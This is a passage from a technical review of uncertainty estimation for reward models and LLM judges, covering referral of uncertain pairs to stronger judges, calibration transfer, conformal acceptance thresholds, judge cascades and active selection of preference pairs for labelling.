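| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by distance | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
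| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. Sending it 44% of RM-Bench's pairs, chosen by uncertainty score, closed 69% of the gap between the two models, compared with 45% when pairs were chosen at random.

Much of that gain could come from recognising topics. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, which make up about a third of the benchmark, the preference model was already 91.2% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 was 92.0% accurate, so there was almost nothing to gain from referring them. A rule that referred no safety pairs and a random two-thirds of the maths, code and chat pairs would also send about 44% of all pairs to the judge. Its expected accuracy would be about 81%, close to the SNGP's 81.9%. Xu and colleagues report only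 the total number of calls to the judge, so their results can't show how well the score finds errors within a topic.

Random choice is also the only baseline they test, in both the main text and the appendix. They don't test the obvious alternative of referring the pairs with the narrowest margins, which needs no Gaussian process. Xu and colleagues' concern about referring real ties, described earlier, matters less here because both benchmarks count one response in each pair as correct.

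In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2 and sent pairs with a narrow plain margin to GPT-6 Astra. The combination scored 2.8 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra alone on RewardBench but 6.7 points lower on JudgeBench. Routing by the plain margin can therefore work well on one set of pairs and badly on another with the same threshold. But the models and judges differ from those in Xu and colleagues' study, so these results don't show which signal is better.

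DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the pairs with high SNGP uncertainty, so the advantage of distance-based routing on RM-Bench is smaller when measured in time. It reached 76.6% in 2,200 seconds, while random routing reached 77.1% in 2,615 seconds. On RewardBench the advantage was still large, with distance-based routing reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds and random routing reaching 89.1% in 541 seconds.

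Xu and colleagues also trained language models with this system. For each of 19,456 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote four responses. They reinforced each response according to its average margin over the other three, counting DeepSeek-R1's verdicts as margins of 2, 0 or −2. The table shows results for the lowest threshold, which sent the most pairs to the judge.

| Source of the reward | Judge calls | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
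|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Judge on distant pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Judge on random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Each Arena-Hard score has a confidence interval of roughly two points either way, so this single difference could be due to chance. Distance-based routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, though not on MT-Bench. This consistency makes a small benefit plausible, but the study reports only one trained model per setting.

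At a threshold of 1.35, the system referred 24% of RewardBench pairs and 27% of RM-Bench pairs, but only 6.6% of the pairs written during training. The trained model's responses therefore scored as more familiar than the benchmarks. That may be correct, because the training was brief and included a penalty for moving away from the original model. But for the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about the heavily optimised responses that uncertainty penalties are meant to guard against. Formenti and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement rose while errors fell, which is a reason not to assume that the score would keep working on such responses.

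### Judges' confidence when style misleads

Developers of commercial judges rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a pair differs from it. Researchers can instead change one feature of the responses and see whether confidence still tracks errors. RM-Bench suits this test because it presents the same content in three writing styles.

Li and colleagues used it to test Jev, the decision model described earlier, as a judge of pairs on 500 prompts, averaging its probabilities over both response orders. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.870 when the better answer was more elaborate, 0.839 when the styles matched and 0.764 on misleading pairs, where the worse answer was more elaborate. Confidence remained useful on the misleading pairs, but errors were more common at the same confidence level. At confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, Jev was wrong on 5% of the pairs with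 matching styles and 17% of the misleading ones. It was reliable on misleading pairs only at 0.99 and above, where it was wrong on 5 of 354.

Jev's confidence was also worse at detecting errors on harder questions. In single runs, its AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.875 on RewardBench to 0.745 on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. GPT-6 Astra's AUROC did not fall (0.894 and 0.907). GPT-6 Astra stated its probabilities in its answers, so the chance-level results for the stated confidence of 2024 judges no longer apply to every judge. Misleading style also reduced its accuracy much less, from 91.8% with matching styles to 90.1%, while Jev's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%.

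But newer judges can also be confident and wrong. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether each of 200 general responses contained a hallucination, without giving them a reference text. The judges agreed with the human labels only 54–56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance. The judges assessed single responses, not pairs, but the results show that confidence can be uninformative when a judge lacks the information it needs.

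Uncertainty might also help a judge reach better verdicts on unfamiliar data. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, studied nine widely used judges in two evaluation settings. They then fine-tuned a judge with uncertainty as an additional input and report that this substantially improved its performance on out-of-distribution data. This is evidence that uncertainty contains useful information, but a judge can become more accurate without its confidence becoming better at identifying its remaining errors.

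### Carrying a correction to new data

Even if confidence still ranks errors on new data, its values may need recalibrating. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to Jev for each task. The best value was 0.65 on RewardBench but 2.15 on JudgeBench, so a temperature fitted on one would push the other's probabilities in the wrong direction. Even on new pairs from the same benchmark, the fitted temperatures raised log loss from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench and from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench, probably because the fits used only 64 and 32 pairs.

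*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested transfer more widely. Judges gave a probability that a single answer was correct in eight domains, including maths, code and summarisation. The researchers fitted a correction in one domain and applied it in another. The table covers 448 such transfers with eight small judges. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

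| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperatures from other domains look surprisingly good here, but the judges' uncorrected probabilities were very poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Even the best correction only lowered it to about 0.24, so much of the benefit may have come from making the probabilities less extreme.

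Corrections fitted on another domain did more harm when the judge was better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. These results come from one judge with 40 questions per domain, but the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

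A drop in accuracy does not reliably show when a correction has stopped working. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation of 0.25 between the change in accuracy and the harm from Platt scaling, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different language model wrote the answers.

Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 0.25 probability of being right and the other half 0.75, and these probabilities are correct. Half of all the answers are then right. In a new domain, the judge gives the same mix of probabilities, but 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones are right. Half are still right, but the calibration error has risen from zero to 0.5.

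Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled data alone without assumptions about how the labels there relate to the inputs. The same inputs are compatible with an answer being right 25% or 75% of the time, so any probability a method gives will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. The proof also applies to distance from the training data, which depends only on the inputs once training is over. A distance score can show that a pair is unfamiliar, but users need labels from the new domain to find out how often the classifier is wrong there.

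## When can uncertainty decide which verdicts to accept or refer?

Users can decide which verdicts to accept based on uncertainty when it is generally higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones and they have a few hundred labelled pairs similar to those they want judged. They can then set an uncertainty threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts close to a chosen target. This reduces coverage, the share of pairs whose verdicts are accepted. At a 10% target error rate, coverage for judges from 2024 ranged from a quarter of the pairs to nearly all of them, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

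### Why a tuned threshold misses its target

In selective prediction, the classifier gives a verdict when its uncertainty is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Users can drop the pairs it abstains on or refer them to a stronger judge or a person. If the probabilities are calibrated and users know how much worse an error is than a referral, Chow's rule gives the threshold. Users often can't make that comparison, so they choose an acceptable error rate instead.

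If we choose the loosest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts on labelled pairs are wrong, the true error rate may still be above 10%. The observed error rate depends partly on chance, and searching through many thresholds makes us more likely to pick one whose observed rate is low by chance. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labelled pairs and 20 of the verdicts are wrong. A classifier with a true error rate of 12% would make 20 or fewer errors nearly a quarter of the time.

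Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tuned a threshold for GPT-4-turbo on 500 labelled pairs and tested it on the remaining pairs. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data, and the threshold met its target in only about half of them.

### An acceptance rule with a safety margin

*SCOPE* adds a margin to the tuned threshold. It averages the judge's preference on each calibration pair over both response orders and uses the entropy of that average as the pair's uncertainty score. For each possible threshold, it sums a penalty over the accepted verdicts, adding 1 − α for each wrong verdict and subtracting α for each correct one, where α is the target error rate. It picks the loosest threshold with a total of at most −1.

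With a target error rate of 10%, each wrong verdict adds 0.9 and each correct one subtracts 0.1. The total for m accepted verdicts with k errors is k − 0.1m, so 200 accepted verdicts may include at most 19 errors. The table shows four possible thresholds for one judge.

| Accepted | Wrong | Total | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| 50 | 6 | +1 | No |
| 200 | 19 | −1 | Yes |
| 300 | 33 | +3 | No |

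The method would choose the threshold that accepts 200 verdicts, even though a stricter one fails. It needs at least ten accepted verdicts without an error at a 10% target, or 20 at a 5% target, before any threshold can qualify. If none qualifies, the judge abstains on every pair.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration pairs and the new pair are equally likely to have come in any order. The new pair is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 pairs, so its expected penalty should equal the average over all of them. The calibration penalties sum to at most −1 and the new pair adds at most 0.9, so the average is negative. A negative expected penalty means that the error rate among accepted verdicts is below 10%.

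This argument fails, and the exact guarantee is false in general, because the method fits its threshold to the calibration pairs and not to the new pair. Suppose a judge's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, and 12% of its verdicts are wrong. Every threshold then gives a 12% error rate, so the method can meet a 10% target only by abstaining on everything. But there is a 28% chance that the ten least uncertain calibration verdicts are all right, and when they are, the method starts accepting verdicts.

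The difficulty arises because loosening the threshold can either raise or lower the penalty. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the general method, showed that the method's guarantee can fail badly for such penalties. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use the same penalty as *SCOPE* and claim only that their method controls the error rate as the calibration set grows large.

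Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows how large the excess can be. For the same rule without the −1 margin, the expected penalty on a new example is at most

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1),

where K measures how many places the threshold moves in the ranking when one example is removed. The error rate among accepted verdicts can then exceed the target by at most β divided by the coverage. (Angelopoulos omits this division, which matters when coverage is low.) If confidence ranks errors well, K is small. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006, so at 50% coverage the excess would be at most about 1.2 percentage points. More labels also help. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find that for a fixed set of candidate thresholds, the possible excess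 shrinks with the square root of the calibration sample, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

### How many verdicts survive

*SCOPE* used 2,000 pairs without ties from each benchmark, half of them for calibration, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows coverage, then the error rate among accepted verdicts, for a target error rate of 10%.

| Strategy | Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench |
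|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100%, 26.9% | 100%, 22.1% | 100%, 13.4% |
| Accept confidence above 90% | 90.7%, 25.1% | 95.8%, 20.4% | 84.5%, 9.4% |
| Tuned threshold | 10.2%, 11.6% | 53.0%, 11.4% | 87.2%, 10.1% |
| *SCOPE* | 24.6%, 9.7% | 46.6%, 9.7% | 93.5%, 9.9% |

Using the judge's confidence without adjustment removed few errors in the first two cases. The tuned threshold exceeded 10% in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, but by at most 0.3 percentage points in nine of them. *SCOPE* stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%, so the gap in its proof did little harm on these data.

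The methods behind these coverage figures differ in both the acceptance rule and the score it uses. The confidence cut-off and the tuned threshold use the ordinary token probability from one response order, while *SCOPE* uses both orders. With the same scores and the same search for the loosest threshold, a rule with a safety margin could never accept more verdicts than one without it. The rise in coverage from 10.2% to 24.6% on MT-Bench must therefore come from the better score and the better verdicts, not from the acceptance rule.

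Coverage falls steeply as the target gets stricter, as these results for MT-Bench show.

| Target error rate | Qwen2.5-7B coverage | Llama-3.1-70B coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

Part of this drop may come from disagreement among the people who labelled the pairs, not from the judges. If each label is one person's choice, no judge can match 95% of the labels on pairs where people split 80 to 20. A 5% target then restricts the judge to pairs on which almost everyone agrees, and the judge also has to recognise those pairs.

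### A guarantee for a single calibration set

A user has only one calibration set, so their error rate may differ from an average over 1,000 splits. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, the threshold is based on about 250 accepted calibration verdicts. An error rate of 10% measured on 250 verdicts has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 11% or 12%.

Jung and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, that at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a threshold that meets the target. For each threshold, they calculate the highest true error rate that is plausible given the errors observed. With 200 accepted verdicts and a 10% target, their method allows at most 14 errors, compared with 19 under *SCOPE*'s rule. If the true error rate were 10%, 14 or fewer errors would occur only about 9% of the time.

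They use fixed-sequence testing to limit the risk of choosing a bad threshold by luck when searching through many. The method starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping at the first one that fails. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Testing all the thresholds and keeping the best would make it more likely that a bad one is chosen by luck.

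The framework assumes that disagreement with people falls steadily as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* objects that this may not be true in practice, and trains a separate confidence estimator instead. The objection matters more for coverage than for the guarantee. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, the argument about the strictest bad threshold holds however disagreement varies with confidence. But if errors cluster among the most confident verdicts, the search stops early and the judge abstains on pairs it could have judged well.

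### From cheap judges to expensive ones

Jung and colleagues apply the same test to a series of judges. Mistral-7B judges every pair. Pairs on which its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those on which GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low go to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains. They calibrate each judge only on pairs the earlier judges passed on to it, and divide the 10% chance of failure equally among the three.

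The table compares this cascade with GPT-4-turbo alone on Reddit summaries, where the target was 90% agreement with people, and on Chatbot Arena, where it was 85%. "Met" is the share of 1,000 random splits in which the accepted verdicts reached the target.

| Method | Summaries: coverage | Met | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence above the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
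| GPT-4, tuned threshold | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade met its target far more often than the tuned threshold did, with about the same coverage. On Chatbot Arena, the two cheaper judges gave 82.5% of the accepted verdicts.

How much the cascade saves depends on the target and on how many times each judge runs. At an 80% target, with one run per judge, it reached 80.2% agreement on 77.6% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, for 21.5% of the cost of having GPT-4 judge every pair once. GPT-4's own agreement was 77.8%. A cascade without GPT-4 cut the cost to 12.6% but covered only 68.3% of pairs. At an 85% target, with one run per judge, the full cascade cost 65.5% as much as GPT-4. Five runs per judge raised coverage by only 2.3 percentage points and cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 pass. These costs cover only calls to OpenAI's models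 and exclude any human work on pairs that no judge accepted. The prices and models are also several generations old, so the savings need to be measured again for current judges.

The five runs come from simulated annotators, the confidence score described earlier. In the original version, the examples in each run are one person's choices, and the score is the average of the probabilities from all the runs. Compared with the ordinary token probability, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons. But examples with random labels gave 0.113 and 0.705, so most of the gain probably came from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating people. On the Reddit summaries, real labels raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755, while random labels hardly improved it. *SCOPE*'s results may be weaker because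 it uses the share of runs that agree, which discards information.

Referral only helps if the next judge can do better. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge can't settle real disagreement between people. This limits referral based on confidence scores, because they measure total uncertainty, which includes that disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the system abstained, compared with 90.2% on pairs it judged. If people had chosen at random, the average would have been about 69–75%, because random choices also produce majorities. People therefore disagreed more about the abstained pairs, but many of those pairs still had an answer that most people preferred and that a better judge might have found.

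The same judge can also give a second opinion once it has more information. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, study judges that decide whether a single factual answer is correct. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web and asks it again, then abstains if the judge is still uncertain. At a 20% target, the system accepted about 45% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts on trivia questions from TriviaQA without a search. The guarantee holds for two thresholds chosen in advance, but the main method tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest coverage. This brings back the problem of lucky thresholds, which a stricter version in the paper corrects for. A search could help when a preference depends on which answer is true, but it is unlikely to help with matters of taste.

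### Counting errors over all pairs

The acceptance rules so far limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, limit the share of all pairs that get a wrong verdict. Their judge outputs a set of possible winners: {A}, {B}, or {A, B} when it abstains. An abstention never counts as an error, so a stricter threshold can only reduce the loss. This avoids the gap in *SCOPE*'s proof, and with n calibration pairs the rule is simply

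(number of wrong verdicts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 calibration pairs and a 10% target, the judge can give wrong verdicts on up to 99 of them. If it accepts only half of the pairs, nearly 20% of its accepted verdicts can be wrong. This target suits a team that has people label every pair the judge abstains on and cares about the error rate of the finished dataset, but not a team that discards those pairs and uses only the accepted verdicts.

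Cheng and colleagues also combine several judges by majority vote. Different models spread their probabilities differently, so a suitable threshold might be 0.05 away from 50:50 for one judge and 0.20 for another. With a shared threshold of 0.20, the first judge would almost always abstain. They therefore calibrate a threshold for each judge, then multiply all the thresholds by a common factor chosen so that the panel's vote meets the target. On 1,800 human-labelled pairs of dialogue responses, this accepted more pairs than the other methods that met the target. However, they used the same calibration pairs to set the individual thresholds and the common factor, which weakens the guarantee. Setting the individual thresholds on a separate set of pairs would avoid this.

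### Preference cycles

Acceptance rules treat each pair separately, so they can accept verdicts that contradict one another. For example, a judge may produce a cycle by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the responses have a true order, at least one of these verdicts is wrong, and users can discover this without labels.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for such cycles in four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. For each of 30 documents, the judges compared every pair among eight summaries. When they judged coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33–50% of the documents had at least one. When Llama judged fluency, 67% of the documents did.

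The contrast is partly expected because eight summaries contain 56 groups of three. If cycles were scattered at random, a cycle rate of 0.8% would produce at least one cycle in about 36% of documents, close to the 33% observed for Llama on coherence. Mistral-Small's cycles were concentrated in certain documents. Scattered at random, its 4.1% rate would affect about 90% of documents, but only half had a cycle, and in the worst one 30% of the groups were cyclic.

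A cycle is a reasonable reason to refer all three pairs, especially when several cycles occur for the same prompt, but it is weaker evidence of a serious mistake, because cycles arise easily among responses of nearly equal quality. Reversing verdicts to remove cycles did not consistently bring the judges' rankings closer to human ones. For reward models, the absence of cycles is uninformative because they can't produce them.

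### What the average leaves out

An error rate guaranteed across all accepted verdicts may not hold within each topic. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are medical, the classifier accepts the same share of pairs on every topic, and its accepted verdicts are wrong on 30% of medical pairs and 5% of the others. The overall error rate is 10%, so the threshold meets a 10% target, but the medical verdicts are too unreliable to use. Users can calibrate each topic separately, but each topic then needs its own labels.

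Exchangeability also fails when new pairs differ from the calibration pairs. If medical pairs rise to two-fifths of the total, the error rate in the example becomes 15%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Changes within a topic can be just as harmful. As described earlier, Jev was wrong far more often at the same confidence when the worse response was more elaborate. A threshold calibrated on pairs whose two responses match in style would therefore accept far too many errors on pairs like these.

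Jung and colleagues tested their cascade under one kind of shift, splitting Chatbot Arena so that the calibration and test pairs came from different chatbots. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits, with 85.2% agreement, though coverage was 55.4% instead of 63.2%. At a 90% target, coverage was only 31.8%. These results are encouraging for teams that add new chatbots to an existing leaderboard. But the shift was mild, because the researchers divided the chatbots at random and the prompts came from the same site. The test didn't cover new topics or responses from a model trained to score well with the judge.

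Weighting the calibration pairs can correct for some shifts. In the medical example, each medical pair would count twice and every other pair 0.75 times, to match the mix of topics in the new data. The weighted error rate would then be 15%, and the method would choose a stricter threshold. This works only if accuracy within each topic stays the same and the calibration set includes every kind of pair that appears later. It can't correct for responses that exploit a weakness the calibration pairs never exposed. How well weighting works on preference pairs is still an open question. Angelopoulos notes that the theory extends to weighted data but leaves this to future work, and *SCOPE* lists distribution shift as a limitation without testing a correction.

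Labelling a random sample of the accepted verdicts on new data requires no such assumptions. To be 90% confident that the error rate of accepted verdicts is below 10%, a team needs to find no errors among 22 labelled verdicts, at most one among 38, or at most 14 among 200.

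## Does uncertainty help choose which pairs people should label?

Choosing pairs by uncertainty reduced the number of labels needed by a third or more in some experiments and saved nothing in others. Most of the successful rules combined uncertainty with another criterion, such as favouring new prompts or responses that might be the best available. Simply labelling the most uncertain pairs has a much weaker record.

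Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 human comparisons, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work. Active learning is meant to reach the same accuracy with fewer comparisons. Developers train a classifier on a small labelled set, use it to score a pool of unlabelled pairs, have people label the highest-scoring ones, then retrain and repeat. The usual baseline is labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

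### Four rules for choosing pairs

The simplest rule requires only one model and picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50:50. With an ensemble, developers can instead pick the pairs with the largest variance in the members' probabilities. They can also pick the pairs with the most mutual information between the label and the parameters, a rule often called BALD.

Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and treats it as correct for that choice, for example by picking the response it scores highest. Over many draws, this tries every response that some member ranks first.

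Suppose an ensemble has two members and the pool contains two kinds of pair.

| | Two good poems | Two Swahili answers |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.35 and 0.95 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.693 | 0.647 |
| Variance | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0002 | 0.22 |

The 50:50 rule picks the poems, while the variance and information rules pick the Swahili answers. People disagree about the poems, so a label there is close to a coin flip and can't show which member is right. If we reweight the members by how well they predicted that label, their average prediction moves by 0.0002. The same reweighting after a label on the Swahili pair moves the average from 0.65 to either 0.79 or 0.39, depending on the label. With 1,000 pairs like the poems, 100 like the Swahili answers and money for 500 labels, the 50:50 rule would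 use all 500 on poems.

How much a label tells a reward model depends on how much the two responses' features differ, as well as on how close the prediction is to 50:50. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) show this in *Reviving The Classics* for reward models with a linear final layer. Each label adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the curvature matrix H described earlier, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. For a given z, a pair at 50:50 is the most informative, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 there and only 0.09 at a probability of 0.9. But a pair may be at 50:50 because its responses barely differ. With a single feature, a tie with a difference of 0.1 adds 0.0025, while a 90% prediction with a difference of 2 adds 0.36. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) still favours near-ties, based on the intuition that pairs with small reward differences are the most ambiguous and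 therefore the most informative.

The value of a new label also depends on the labels already collected. In the Laplace example, the curvature was 65 for one feature after 400 pairs and 2 for the other after four pairs. One more label of each kind would raise these by 0.2% and 12.5%. D-optimal design picks the batch that maximises the determinant of H, so it favours the feature with fewer labels.

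### From control tasks to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, learned rewards from comparisons between short recordings of behaviour in simulated robotics and Atari games. They used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which recordings to compare. According to Gleave and Irving, this improved on random choice in about three quarters of tasks, but results varied greatly between them.

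Gleave and Irving then tried active learning on a language model with 417 million parameters, using the human comparisons of Reddit summaries described earlier. They tested the 50:50 rule, the variance rule and Thompson sampling. For each label, they drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human choice for the pair that scored highest. After 4,096 labels and across five seeds, none of the three methods produced significantly more accurate models than random choice, either on Reddit posts or on news articles. They suspect that the 50:50 rule failed for the same reason as in the poem example, since some of these comparisons are much noisier than others. That can't explain the failure of the variance rule, which is designed to ignore this noise.

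In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown compared ensembles and dropout on control tasks, using a fixed set of recordings. On many standard tasks, an agent trained with every reward set to zero did about as well as one trained on the true rewards, so performance on those tasks could not be used to judge a learned reward. The table covers the five tasks they chose because uninformative rewards hurt performance. A score of 100 matches training on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. The labels came from the true reward, not from people.

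| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Running | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on four tasks (all five, according to the paper's text), while using dropout beat random choice in only one of ten comparisons. The scores are averages over only three seeds, and one score is as high as 159, so small differences are weak evidence, but dropout's poor results across the ten comparisons are harder to attribute to noise.

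### Label savings on language models

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same human-labelled summaries and got a better result. They trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, adding 320 labels at a time. With BALD alone, however, they too found no benefit over random choice on Reddit posts. The pool's roughly 92,000 comparisons covered only about 14,000 prompts, and BALD kept choosing several comparisons of the same prompt, so only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

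Their method, BAL-PM, therefore adds a score for new prompts:

score = mutual information + β × ( log D − ψ(n + 1) ),

where D measures how far the prompt is from its neighbours in the pool, n counts the nearby prompts already chosen, ψ is the digamma function and β is 0.01. The first nearby prompt lowers the score by 0.01 nats and the second by another 0.005, so BAL-PM returns to the same area only when the ensemble disagrees enough to justify it.

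BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training pool. The saving on Reddit posts was about the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. These figures exclude the 33,083 labelled pairs used to decide when to stop training. The random baseline used those pairs too, so the comparison is fair, but a team starting without any labels would save less.

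*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger saving with simulated labels. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two to compare. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the preferences. The baseline compared two responses sampled from Gemini Nano without selection.

The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two members of a ten-member ensemble and compares their top-scoring responses. It matched the baseline's performance at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Picking the pair with the largest variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this rule wastes labels on responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor.

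Some of the tenfold saving comes from having 100 responses to choose from. Double Thompson sampling still did much better than a control rule that also chose from 100 responses but used a single reward model without uncertainty. But the evaluation also picked the best of 100 responses and used the same simulator to judge it, which favours rules that concentrate on top responses.

The best rule may also depend on who gives the labels. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses Thompson sampling to choose both responses when the feedback comes from live users, who need good answers. When the feedback comes from paid annotators, who can safely see poor responses, it chooses the second response by the variance of the preference.

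### Newer comparisons

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing pairs on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical experimental-design rules, applied to the final layer, gave the best and most stable results. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling even more efficient.

Melikidze and colleagues compared rules for choosing pairs from a pool of responses by 30 language models, with an LLM judge supplying the labels. They used each set of chosen pairs to train a new reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, and to fine-tune a language model with DPO, tested on four other benchmarks. They treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for fine-tuned models as noise. The table shows the gain over the untrained starting model.

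| Rule for choosing the two responses | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Largest uncertainty | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Favourite of one draw, least favourite of another | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |

The rules designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality did best. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset chosen without active selection. Under the information argument, a reward model should learn little from a pair with an obvious winner, but Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give clearer training signals than comparisons between two strong answers.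 The contribution of uncertainty is less clear, because judging all 30 responses and taking the best and worst also worked well without any uncertainty estimate, and no rule in the comparison picked the largest predicted gap while ignoring uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random choice when a language model is trained on comparisons of its own latest responses. The language models had up to 7 billion parameters, and reward models or GPT-5 models labelled the pairs. Active selection chose the prompts on which the language model's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest margin in the reward implied by DPO. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, random choice gave higher win rates for all three language models tested. Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons with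 its starting version after training on randomly chosen pairs, against 66% after active selection.

Active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained against two of the reward models, choosing pairs at random lowered its accuracy on standard tests by an average of 10 percentage points with one and 12 with the other, because some runs collapsed. Active selection left its accuracy almost unchanged.

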